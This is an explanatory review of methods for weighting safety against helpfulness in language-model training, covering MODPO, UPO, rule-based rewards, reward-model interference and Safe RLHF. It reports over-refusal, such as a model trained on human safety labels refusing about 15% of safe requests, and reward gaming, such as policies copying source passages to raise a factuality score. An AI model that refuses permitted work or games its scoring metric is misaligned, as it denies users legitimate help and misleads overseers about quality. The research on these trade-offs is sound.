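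In that experiment, LLaMA-7B answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. The metrics were relevance, factuality and completeness, scored by models trained on errors that people had marked. The factuality model gave each part of a sentence +1 if it had no factual error and −1 if it had one, and the answer's score was the sum. The researchers tried $v = 0$, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Heavier weights improved the chosen metric without much loss of preference reward, and MODPO beat reinforcement learning at about the same drift from the reference model.

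This result is less convincing because the same models supplied both the training scores and the final evaluation scores. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) to limit how far the policy could exploit the scoring models, but policies trained with a heavy factuality weight still sometimes copied passages from the source. Copying does prevent hallucination, and under a summed score each additional correct clause adds a point, whether or not it helps the reader.

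### When the label contradicts the metric

Badrinath and colleagues object that MODPO's gradient vanishes when people preferred the answer with the worse score. To see when this matters, let $\Delta$ stand for $\beta \log\big(\rho_\pi(x,y^+)/\rho_\pi(x,y^-)\big)$ and $m$ for the margin. The slope of the loss for one labelled pair is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \Delta}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)\big] = -\,\sigma(m - \Delta)$$

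This is always negative, so every training step on the pair favours the preferred answer. The metric can reduce this push almost to zero but cannot reverse it. At the start, when $\Delta = 0$, the push has size $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.50 with no margin, 0.88 when $m = 2$, 0.12 when $m = -2$ and less than 0.01 when $m = -5$.

With one fixed label per pair, nothing moves the policy towards the rejected but safer answer. The loss also keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, whatever the margin, so a model that could fit each pair separately and train forever would reach the same result as DPO, with the margin affecting only how quickly it got there.

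Repeated, noisy labels change this. Suppose many people compare a rude answer with a polite one, and a share $p$ of them prefer the rude one. The polite answer scores $\delta$ higher on the metric. If $\Delta$ now measures the rude answer against the polite one, the average loss has slope $\sigma(\Delta + w\delta) - p$, which is zero at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - w\,\delta$$

The first term is the rude answer's lead in preference reward, so this is exactly the weighted-sum optimum. Suppose 73 of 100 labels favour the rude answer and $w\delta = 2$. At the start of training, each of the 73 pushes towards rudeness with strength 0.12, for a total of 8.7. Each of the other 27 pushes towards politeness with strength 0.88, for a total of 23.8. The net push is therefore towards politeness, although nearly three-quarters of the labels favour the rude answer. The two totals balance when 88 of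 the 100 labels favour the rude answer, and if all of them do, there is no push towards politeness.

Preference datasets rarely contain many labels for the same pair. But a network adjusts the same parameters for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can have much the same effect as conflicting labels on one pair. In an experiment that supports this, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human labels in the question-answering data with random ones, which sets $p$ to one half and leaves the metric as the only training signal. Trained this way on the relevance, factuality and completeness scores, MODPO again produced a better front than reinforcement learning. The margin can therefore override labels if those on comparable pairs disagree often enough.

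Conflicting labels do seem to make results worse in practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour different answers in 54% of BeaverTails pairs. They trained models on equal-sized samples in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs had conflicting labels. MODPO's Pareto front got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose.

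This doesn't show that vanishing gradients were responsible, because the same decline appeared in "DPO soups", which trains one model per objective and then averages their parameters. That method has no margin to weaken a gradient, yet at 90% conflict its results approached those of the model before preference training. Pairs without conflict also contain an answer that is better on both counts, so the model can learn from them how to improve on both, whereas a conflicting pair shows only a trade-off. Removing conflicts had a drawback too, since it narrowed the range of behaviour that adjusting the weights could produce. MODPO still generally beat both DPO soups and a plain weighted sum of DPO losses.

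Newer models show similar trade-offs, though the evidence on MODPO itself is indirect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that margin methods remain sensitive to conflicting gradients, but their experiments test the weighted sum of DPO losses and an adaptive variant. When they trained Qwen3-4B to write good, short summaries, with unequal weights on quality and brevity, both methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other. Their own method, which adjusts each update to favour directions that reduce both losses, improved both objectives.

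### UPO: the metric as a weight on likelihood

UPO gives the metric a separate route into training. It begins by comparing each answer's score with what is normal for the prompt:

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

$A$ is called the advantage. A small network attached to the language model learns the baseline $V(x)$ by expectile regression, a form of squared-error fitting that can penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. With equal penalties, the network learns the average score.

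If the metric were the only goal, the best policy would be $\pi_R \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\alpha A/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the metric. UPO pulls the policy towards $\pi_R$ by reducing the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R \,\|\, \pi) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_R}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can easily sample from $\pi_R$. But an average over $\pi_R$ is, up to a factor that depends on the prompt, an average over the reference model in which each answer counts $e^{\alpha A/\beta}$ times. Badrinath and colleagues drop that factor and use the answers already in the preference data in place of samples from the reference model. Adding the result to an ordinary preference loss gives

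$$L_{\text{UPO}}(\pi) = L_{\text{pref}}(\pi) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[e^{\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ contains both preferred and rejected answers. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term relative to preference, and $\alpha/\beta$ sets how sharply the term distinguishes good scores from bad ones. In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.5 and $\alpha/\beta$ was 5. An answer that scored 0.2 above the baseline then had a weight of 2.7, and one that scored 0.2 below had a weight of 0.37.

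The new term raises the probability of a rejected answer that is safer than the preferred one, regardless of the preference label. In the example just given, it pushes the safer answer up about seven times as strongly as the less safe one. Because both weights are positive, the term also raises the probability of toxic answers in the data, and these become relatively less likely only because safer answers gain more.

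Badrinath and colleagues prove that UPO reaches the weighted-sum optimum, but their proof doesn't cover the loss they used in training. The proof uses the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_R)$, which they avoided in training because it would require sampling from the language model or a less stable correction.

### What happened to toxicity and quality

The experiment used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and two first-generation LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion. The data combined three public dialogue preference datasets. Badrinath and colleagues used KTO as the preference loss, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

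The safety score came from toxic-bert, a public classifier that tests from 2026 still use. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, obscene, insulting, threatening, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. The other metric was a reading-level score based on US school grades:

$$R_{\text{read}} = \min\left\{\max\left\{\frac{9 - \text{grade}}{5},\, 0\right\},\, 1\right\}$$

Text at grade 4 or below earns 1 point, and text at grade 9 or above earns none. The researchers set the weights at 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for reading level because they considered preventing toxicity more important. They did not tune these weights for the main results.

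The preference data only partially supported the safety goal. In 22.2% of pairs, the preferred answer was less safe than the rejected one, according to toxic-bert. Most of these differences must have been small, though, because fewer than 5% of all responses were unsafe, which means at most about a tenth of pairs could contain an unsafe response.

The table counts a violation whenever toxic-bert rates the model's answer as less safe than the dataset's preferred answer to the same prompt in a safety category, such as insults or threats. The violation rate is the share of all these comparisons that are violations, so one answer can count more than once. Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's answer better than the preferred answer.

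| Training | Violations, 10% most unsafe prompts | Violations, all prompts | Quality, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 36.2% | 2.7% | 41.4% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 3.5% | 36.1% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 3.3% | 41.8% |
| MODPO | 46.8% | 4.0% | 38.8% |
| UPO, based on KTO | 28.2% | 2.2% | 44.4% |

Preference training alone made the models more toxic than they were after supervised training. UPO more than reversed this increase. On the most unsafe prompts, its violation rate was 17.5 percentage points lower than that of KTO, the method it builds on, and 8 points lower than that of the supervised models. MODPO's violation rate was 3.4 points lower than DPO's on those prompts but slightly higher over the full set.

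Vanishing gradients are a doubtful explanation for MODPO's weak result. The labels contradicted the classifier in only about a fifth of pairs, so across the dataset the margins should have favoured safety. A simpler explanation is that toxicity was rare. When both answers are harmless, their scores barely differ, the margin is close to zero and MODPO reduces to DPO. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that MODPO's original results were better because Zhou and colleagues used reward models trained on expert annotations of the same dataset. Implementation also mattered. In the first release of the UPO work, MODPO training on LLaMA-13B diverged, and the model wrote only in German and won no comparisons. After the researchers tuned MODPO's settings for the later version, it won 38.8% of comparisons.

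UPO improved safety without lowering quality, but it is uncertain whether it raised quality. On LLaMA-13B, its lead over KTO is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points on each figure. Averaged over all five models in the first release, UPO led KTO by much more, 31.6% to 20.2%, but most of that lead came from the Pythia models, on which KTO did very badly. On the largest Pythia model, about half of the answers from KTO and DPO were more than five times as long as the preferred answer.

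Changing the judging instructions could also reverse the ranking. The main instructions asked GPT-4 to pick the safer and more helpful answer without unnecessary length. With the instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, plain DPO on LLaMA-13B won 58.1% of comparisons and UPO built on DPO won 48.9%. Across methods, the AlpacaEval win rate had a correlation of 0.90 with answer length.

### How much of the gain came from the metric

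UPO differs from KTO in two ways: it uses the toxicity score, and it spends part of its training imitating the answers in the dataset. The imitation alone could improve a model, for instance by stopping it from rambling. When Badrinath and colleagues replaced the toxicity score with a random number between 0 and 1, UPO won 47.4% of quality comparisons on LLaMA-13B, slightly more than with the real score. The quality gain therefore probably comes from the imitation. They reported no toxicity figures for the random version, so we can't tell from this test how much of the safety gain also comes from imitation.

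The researchers' comparison with an offline form of PPO gives more reason for caution. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and this version learned from the dataset's answers instead of generating new ones. Over the full set of prompts, its violation rate was 2.5% without the metric and 2.4% with the metric added to its reward. The difference is within the margin of error, and UPO's 2.2% is not clearly lower than the 2.4%.

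Varying the metric's weights gives the best evidence that it matters. The researchers trained UPO on LLaMA-13B with many combinations of safety and reading-level weights, always summing to 1. The correlation between weight and resulting score was 0.75 for reading level and 0.48 for safety. All of these models included the imitation term, so that term alone cannot explain the pattern. Equal weights of 0.5 gave better quality judgements than the original 0.95 and 0.05, but worse safety. In a separate run using only the reading-level score, the average reading level of answers fell from grade 9.2 under KTO to 7.0, again without a loss of quality.

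Reading level may be easier to control than toxicity because the model can learn about it from nearly every answer, while toxic answers are rare. But the two weights moved in opposite directions by design, so the safety correlation partly reflects the effect of lowering the reading-level weight.

The overall strength of the metric had no clear effect on safety within the range tested:

| Setting changed (LLaMA-13B) | Violations, 10% most unsafe prompts | Reading-level score | Quality |
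|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$) | 23.8% | 0.51 | 44.4% |
| $\gamma = 0.3$ | 20.1% | 0.46 | 43.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.85$ | 24.1% | 0.46 | 44.8% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 23.3% | 0.50 | 43.1% |

Doubling $\alpha$ changed the violation rate by half a point, and weakening the whole term by lowering $\gamma$ appeared to reduce violations, but all of these differences are within the margin of error. Badrinath and colleagues consider this stability a practical advantage because training does not collapse if a developer picks slightly wrong values. It also means that a developer could not have reduced toxicity by raising $\alpha$.

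Dropping the preference loss had a much larger effect. In the first release, the researchers trained LLaMA-13B with the weighted likelihood term alone and gave each preferred answer an extra point. Violations on the 5% most unsafe prompts fell from 10.5% to 5.8%, but quality fell from 44.4% to 30.6% because the answers were less helpful.

All of the violation rates depend on toxic-bert, which also supplied the training score. Badrinath and colleagues defend this as the most direct way to check whether training had optimised its target. It is a reasonable test of the optimiser, but it cannot show whether the policy learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. In one breakdown of the results, a gap of 0.001 from the preferred answer was enough to count as a violation, so an answer could count as a violation without being toxic. Toxic-bert also has no category for dangerous instructions, so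 a politely worded guide to making a weapon could pass.

The models are small and date from 2023. The researchers chose them partly because newer models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma, had already been made safer, which would have left less for the added score to improve. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what a toxicity classifier would add to a model that has already had safety training.

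## OpenAI's rule-based rewards, with weights fitted to a safety policy

A toxicity classifier gives every answer a single score, but developers often want more specific behavior, such as a brief refusal of one request, a sympathetic refusal of another and an answer to a third that only sounds dangerous. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned such requirements into a reward. They scored each answer on about 20 features and fitted the features' weights so that the total reward ranked answers as a written policy required. The resulting models refused far fewer safe requests than models trained on human safety labels, but produced somewhat more unsafe content. OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since launching GPT-4.

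The forerunner was DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the researchers divided good behaviour into 23 rules and asked people to try to make the chatbot break them. They used 14,576 of the resulting dialogues to train a model that estimates whether an answer breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, they added the average rule score to a normalised preference reward, so every rule had equal weight. Training on preference alone had increased rule violations. With both rewards, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of the dialogues where people tried to make it break one.

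### From a written policy to features

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid that much labelling. Labels go out of date when a policy changes, and annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own judgement. For example, some of OpenAI's annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

The safety policy in the experiments (a set of written rules, not the language model in training) sorts requests into three groups:

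- **Hard refusal:** a request for malware, for instance, should get a short apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- **Soft refusal:** a user who asks about methods of suicide should get an answer that acknowledges their distress but gives no methods.
- **Comply:** the model should answer everything else, including requests to classify or translate hateful text.

OpenAI later introduced safe-completions, which judge the answer instead of the request.

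The researchers then wrote 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt, the answer and one proposition, and replies yes or no. The probabilities it gives to those two words provide an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the proposition is to be true. The grader was trained only to be helpful, because such a model identified disallowed content more precisely.

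Rules sort responses into five classes based on the propositions: ideal, acceptable with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. An ideal hard refusal, for example, contains an apology and a refusal and has none of the undesired traits. To get the probability of each class, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale so that the five add up to 1. These class probabilities and the individual propositions are the features $\phi_i$. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

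The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the preference reward $r$, which in this case comes from comparisons of helpfulness alone:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The accuracy of the features depends on the grader. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune its instructions. A grader comparable in size to GPT-4 judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, while the next size down judged 74.8% correctly. In training runs, smaller graders led to about the same level of safety but more over-refusal.

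### Fitting the weights

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed ranked answers. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had a model write four answers to their specifications. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. Because the researchers had specified the flaws in advance, they knew the ranking without annotators.

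They then chose the weights that minimised a hinge loss:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_a$ is an answer that the policy ranks above $y_b$, and the average covers all such pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. If the lead is smaller or the order is wrong, the pair's loss is the shortfall from that 1-point lead.

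Suppose a user asks for malware. Answer A is a short refusal with a helpfulness reward of 0.5, and answer B supplies the code and has a helpfulness reward of 2.0. The grader gives A a probability of 0.9 of being ideal and 0.1 of being disallowed, and the reverse for B. Let the "ideal" feature have weight $u$ and the "disallowed" feature weight $-u$, and ignore the other features. A's total reward minus B's is then $-1.5 + 1.6u$.

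| Weight $u$ | Total for A | Total for B | Lead of A | Hinge loss | Share of A at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 | 2.50 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 52% |
| 1.56 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 73% |
| 10 | 8.50 | −6.00 | 14.50 | 0 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that A and B are the only possible answers and that the reference model gives them equal probability. At $u = 0$, the helpfulness reward ranks the malware higher. A weight of 1 narrowly puts the answers in the right order. The loss reaches zero at a weight of about 1.56, and a higher weight would not reduce it further. The researchers also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at the strongest setting that did not increase ranking errors. OpenAI says the aim is to enforce the safety preferences while changing the total reward no more than necessary, so that the preference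 reward can still guide things such as writing style.

Fitting also solves most of the problem of scale. If every helpfulness reward doubled, the fitted $u$ would rise to 2.5. However, the required lead of 1 point is still a choice. At $\beta = 1$, the model in the example would supply malware 27% of the time even with a hinge loss of zero, although a weaker KL penalty would make this rarer.

There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Developers can check the weights before any reinforcement learning by counting how often a flawed answer outranks the ideal one. The helpfulness reward alone barely distinguished ideal refusals from flawed ones or from disallowed content. With the rules added, this error rate on held-out prompts was 0.3% for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for requests the model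 should answer. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had used the same rules to filter the synthetic answers.

### Fitted weights against weights set by hand

In an appendix, Mu and colleagues replace the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones: 1 for ideal answers, 1/3 for acceptable ones, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical ones and −1 for disallowed content. A second version multiplies all of these by 10. The table shows the results for medium-sized models, along with two experiments that remove part of the method. "Example answers" are the ideal synthetic answers, which the main version also imitates in supervised training before reinforcement learning. (The appendix appears to swap the headings of the two columns on safety and over-refusal; the order here follows the paper's text.)

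| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Example answers, no rule reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rule reward, no example answers | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |

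The hand-set weights made the models refuse more safe requests, and the larger ones also made them safer. Neither version is clearly worse than the fitted weights overall, since a developer who cared mainly about safety might prefer the weights multiplied by 10. The small hand-set weights failed on style, probably because they separate an ideal refusal from an acceptable one by only two-thirds of a point, which the helpfulness reward can easily outweigh. Fitting the weights gives a reasonable balance without a search.

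The example answers alone raised safety by about 4 points without increasing over-refusal. The rule reward alone raised safety by about 11 points, but it also raised the refusal rate on safe requests by 7 points. Using both kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the extra refusals.

The mix of training prompts also acts as a weight, and the fitting doesn't set it. When the researchers changed the ratio between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer in reinforcement learning, models shifted along the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The style of soft refusals was also poor until they raised the number of prompts calling for them from about a quarter of the number of safe requests to roughly the same number. A developer who reports only the reward weights therefore leaves out part of what determines the balance.

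Later systems have set the weights on safety rules in other ways. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds three weighted terms to a basic safety score. Giving one term four times the weight of each of the others made training unstable and lowered the final scores. *ENCORE* (2025) gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread widely across the scale (high entropy), because such rules tended to be less accurate. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) chooses five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of answers and averages them equally. It favours rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. Later work on grading rubrics also fits weights to rankings.

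### The comparison with human safety labels

For the main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a second model on human safety data. Annotators who had spent months labelling similar prompts collected four answers to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. These ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, and the rest were helpfulness comparisons. They trained a third model on helpfulness data alone.

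The table gives results for the largest models. In the human evaluation, researchers from the team judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. XSTest is a public set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The WildChat test used 790 prompts from real chatbot conversations that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe.

| Test | Helpfulness data only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
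|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: no disallowed content | 93.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Human evaluation: safe requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| XSTest: safe requests not refused | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| WildChat: no disallowed content, judged by the rules' grader | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| WildChat: same, judged by OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| WildChat: same, judged by Meta's Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

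The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. When a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and said it couldn't help. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored only about 1 point lower on safe requests than the helpful-only model. All three models scored similarly on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and language.

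Mu and colleagues summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, helpfulness data 95.8 and human safety data 91.7. The F1 score gives the two percentages equal weight, but many developers would consider an unsafe answer worse than an over-refusal. If one percentage point of unsafe answers is as bad as $k$ points of over-refusal, rule-based rewards beat human safety data only when $k$ is below about 4.5. On OpenAI's internal automated test, which used different prompts, the limit is about 2.1.

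The safety gap is clearer on the WildChat prompts, all of which had triggered the moderation model. About four-fifths of the prompts in the human evaluation were safe, which left few chances to produce disallowed content. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-trained model gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the model trained on human labels, according to both the moderation model and Llama Guard 2, and more than 20 times as often according to the rules' own grader.

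In the medium-sized helpful-only models, reinforcement learning on helpfulness data raised the share of answers without disallowed content from 71.1% to 84.9%, although the data contained no unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues suspect that the preference comparisons rewarded politeness, which may be correlated with safety. Preference training had the opposite effect in the toxicity experiments on Pythia and LLaMA models, so training on helpfulness data can make a model more or less safe.

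### Whether better labels would have closed the gap

The first version of the human baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in its training data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. To partly correct this, the researchers replaced one imperfect answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and retrained the model. The published results come from this corrected version.

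Further repairs might have reduced over-refusal again, and there is some evidence that preference data can do this. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which training very safe models on preferences for a stronger model's answers reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same. More labels of the same kind would probably have helped less. When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 answers, the medium-sized model still accepted 71.5% of safe requests, compared with 75.3% when trained on the full set.

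Adding the rules to the human-trained reward model was much more effective. The medium-sized model then accepted 91.7% of safe requests, up from 75.3%, but the share of its answers without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. Rules can act more directly here because they penalise each needless refusal the model produces in training, whereas a reward model has to learn that penalty from examples. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a similar direct signal on harmless prompts, averaging the score from a general reward model with the score from a judge that discourages refusals.

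The comparison therefore shows that rules reached a good balance with little labelling, but it doesn't rule out that preference data could reach the same balance.

### Whether the grader favoured its own model

As with toxic-bert in the UPO experiments, the grader supplied both the training reward and most of the automatic safety scores, so its mistakes could have inflated the trained model's scores. In the evaluation, Mu and colleagues reduced this risk by using new prompts, converting each proposition to a plain yes or no, and leaving out the fitted weights. These steps don't remove errors that the grader makes in both training and testing, so the separate checks matter more.

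Those checks found little sign of inflated safety scores. On WildChat, the grader gave the rule-trained model 96.0%, and the other two classifiers gave it 95.9% and 95.2%. On XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, the grader and GPT-4 both gave it 99.5%. The grader also did not consistently score the model it had trained higher than others. It rated 93.8% of the medium-sized human-data model's hard refusals as ideal in style, compared with 76.7% for the rule-trained model.

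None of the checks is perfect. OpenAI's moderation model had also helped select the training prompts and filter the synthetic answers. The human evaluators worked on the project and knew the safety policy well, so blinding protected against favouritism but not against shared assumptions about what counts as safe. Llama Guard 2 is the most independent safety check, and it ranked the three models in the same order.

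### Conflict inside a single reward model

Rule-based rewards keep the safety score outside the reward model, whereas the human baseline taught one reward model both helpfulness and safety. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined what such joint training does. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part of a public preference dataset, the harmless part or both, and tested whether each scored the right answer above the wrong one. On XSTest, the averages were as follows:

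| Reward model trained on | Prompts it should refuse | Prompts it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The mixed models fell short of the better specialist by about 13 points on refusals and 27 points on safe requests. The larger loss on safe requests resembles the over-refusal of OpenAI's human-data model, although Tanwar and Atanasova did not train a language model with any of these rewards. The mixed models also tended to give scores closer to zero, even when they ranked the answers correctly. When rewards are less spread out, any metric added with a fixed weight has more influence.

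To find a cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons most active in each specialist model. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons unique to one objective lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less.

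The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if the activity from both specialists changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if the directions were opposite. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so the evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons comes mainly from the harmlessness tests.

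Model size may matter a great deal. On held-out data of the kind each model had trained on, the version of a 135-million-parameter model trained on mixed data scored about 6 points below the average of the two specialized versions. The gap shrank to 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the results may be weak evidence about the reward models that large developers use. A separate safety score would avoid interference within the reward model at any size.

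## Safety as a condition instead of a term

Even when a weight is fitted to a safety policy, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a lapse in safety. Two other approaches don't fix this tradeoff in advance. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, limits average harm and adjusts the weight during training until the model meets the limit. The reward used for safe-completions training in OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an answer that scores zero on safety gets zero reward.

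### Separate labels for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) began by collecting separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised reply can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

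The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary preference reward $r$. The harm labels trained a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores, with the loss

$$L(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\ell_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(\ell_s\,C(x,y_s)\big)\big]$$

$y_h$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_s$ the safer one. The label $\ell$ is +1 for an answer crowdworkers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, a reference point that a preference reward lacks.

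Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Apart from the KL penalty, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda J, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d$$

The developer chooses $d$, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the weight on the cost, and training updates it along with the policy:

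$$\log \lambda_{k+1} = \log \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_k$$

The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit ($J > 0$) and falls when it is below the limit ($J < 0$). The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes.

### A few updates with numbers

Suppose a policy can answer a dangerous request in two ways, and the reference model gives both the same probability. A detailed harmful answer has a preference reward of 2 and a cost of 1. A refusal scores 0 on both. The developer allows at most 10% harmful answers, so $J$ is the harmful share minus 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy's odds of giving the harmful answer are $e^{2-\lambda}$. The table is for a policy that reaches this optimum between updates.

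| Update | $\lambda$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Harmful share | $\lambda$, $\alpha = 1.2$ | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 73% | 1.00 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.37 | 65% | 2.13 | 47% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 50% | 5.45 | 3% |
| 3 | 2.99 | 27% | 3.46 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.86 | 13% | 4.99 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.13 | 11% | 3.65 | 16% |

With the smaller step, the multiplier rises smoothly towards 4.20, where exactly 10% of answers are harmful. With the larger step, it overshoots that value, and the policy alternates between refusing too often and giving too many harmful answers.

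Such swings also occur in practice. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce their limits only weakly. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes modifying the updates to both the policy and the multiplier to damp the swings.

### From a weight to a limit

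If every preference reward in the example doubled, the multiplier would settle at 6.20 instead of 4.20, and the harmful share would still be 10%. With a fixed weight of 4.20, the same doubling would raise the share to 45%. With a constraint, the developer doesn't need to know the scale of the preference reward, but must decide how much harm to accept. That decision is clearer when the cost is a yes-or-no label, because an average cost-model score of, say, −2 doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful answers.

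In theory, the best policy under an attainable limit is also the best policy for some weighted sum, because average reward and average cost are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex. In the example, a fixed weight of 4.20 gives the same result as the 10% limit.

Without a KL penalty, no weight would select the 10% mixture. Any weight below 2 would make the policy always give the harmful answer, and any weight above 2 would make it always refuse. At exactly 2, the answers tie, so every mixture of them scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the policy that the constraints require.

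### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

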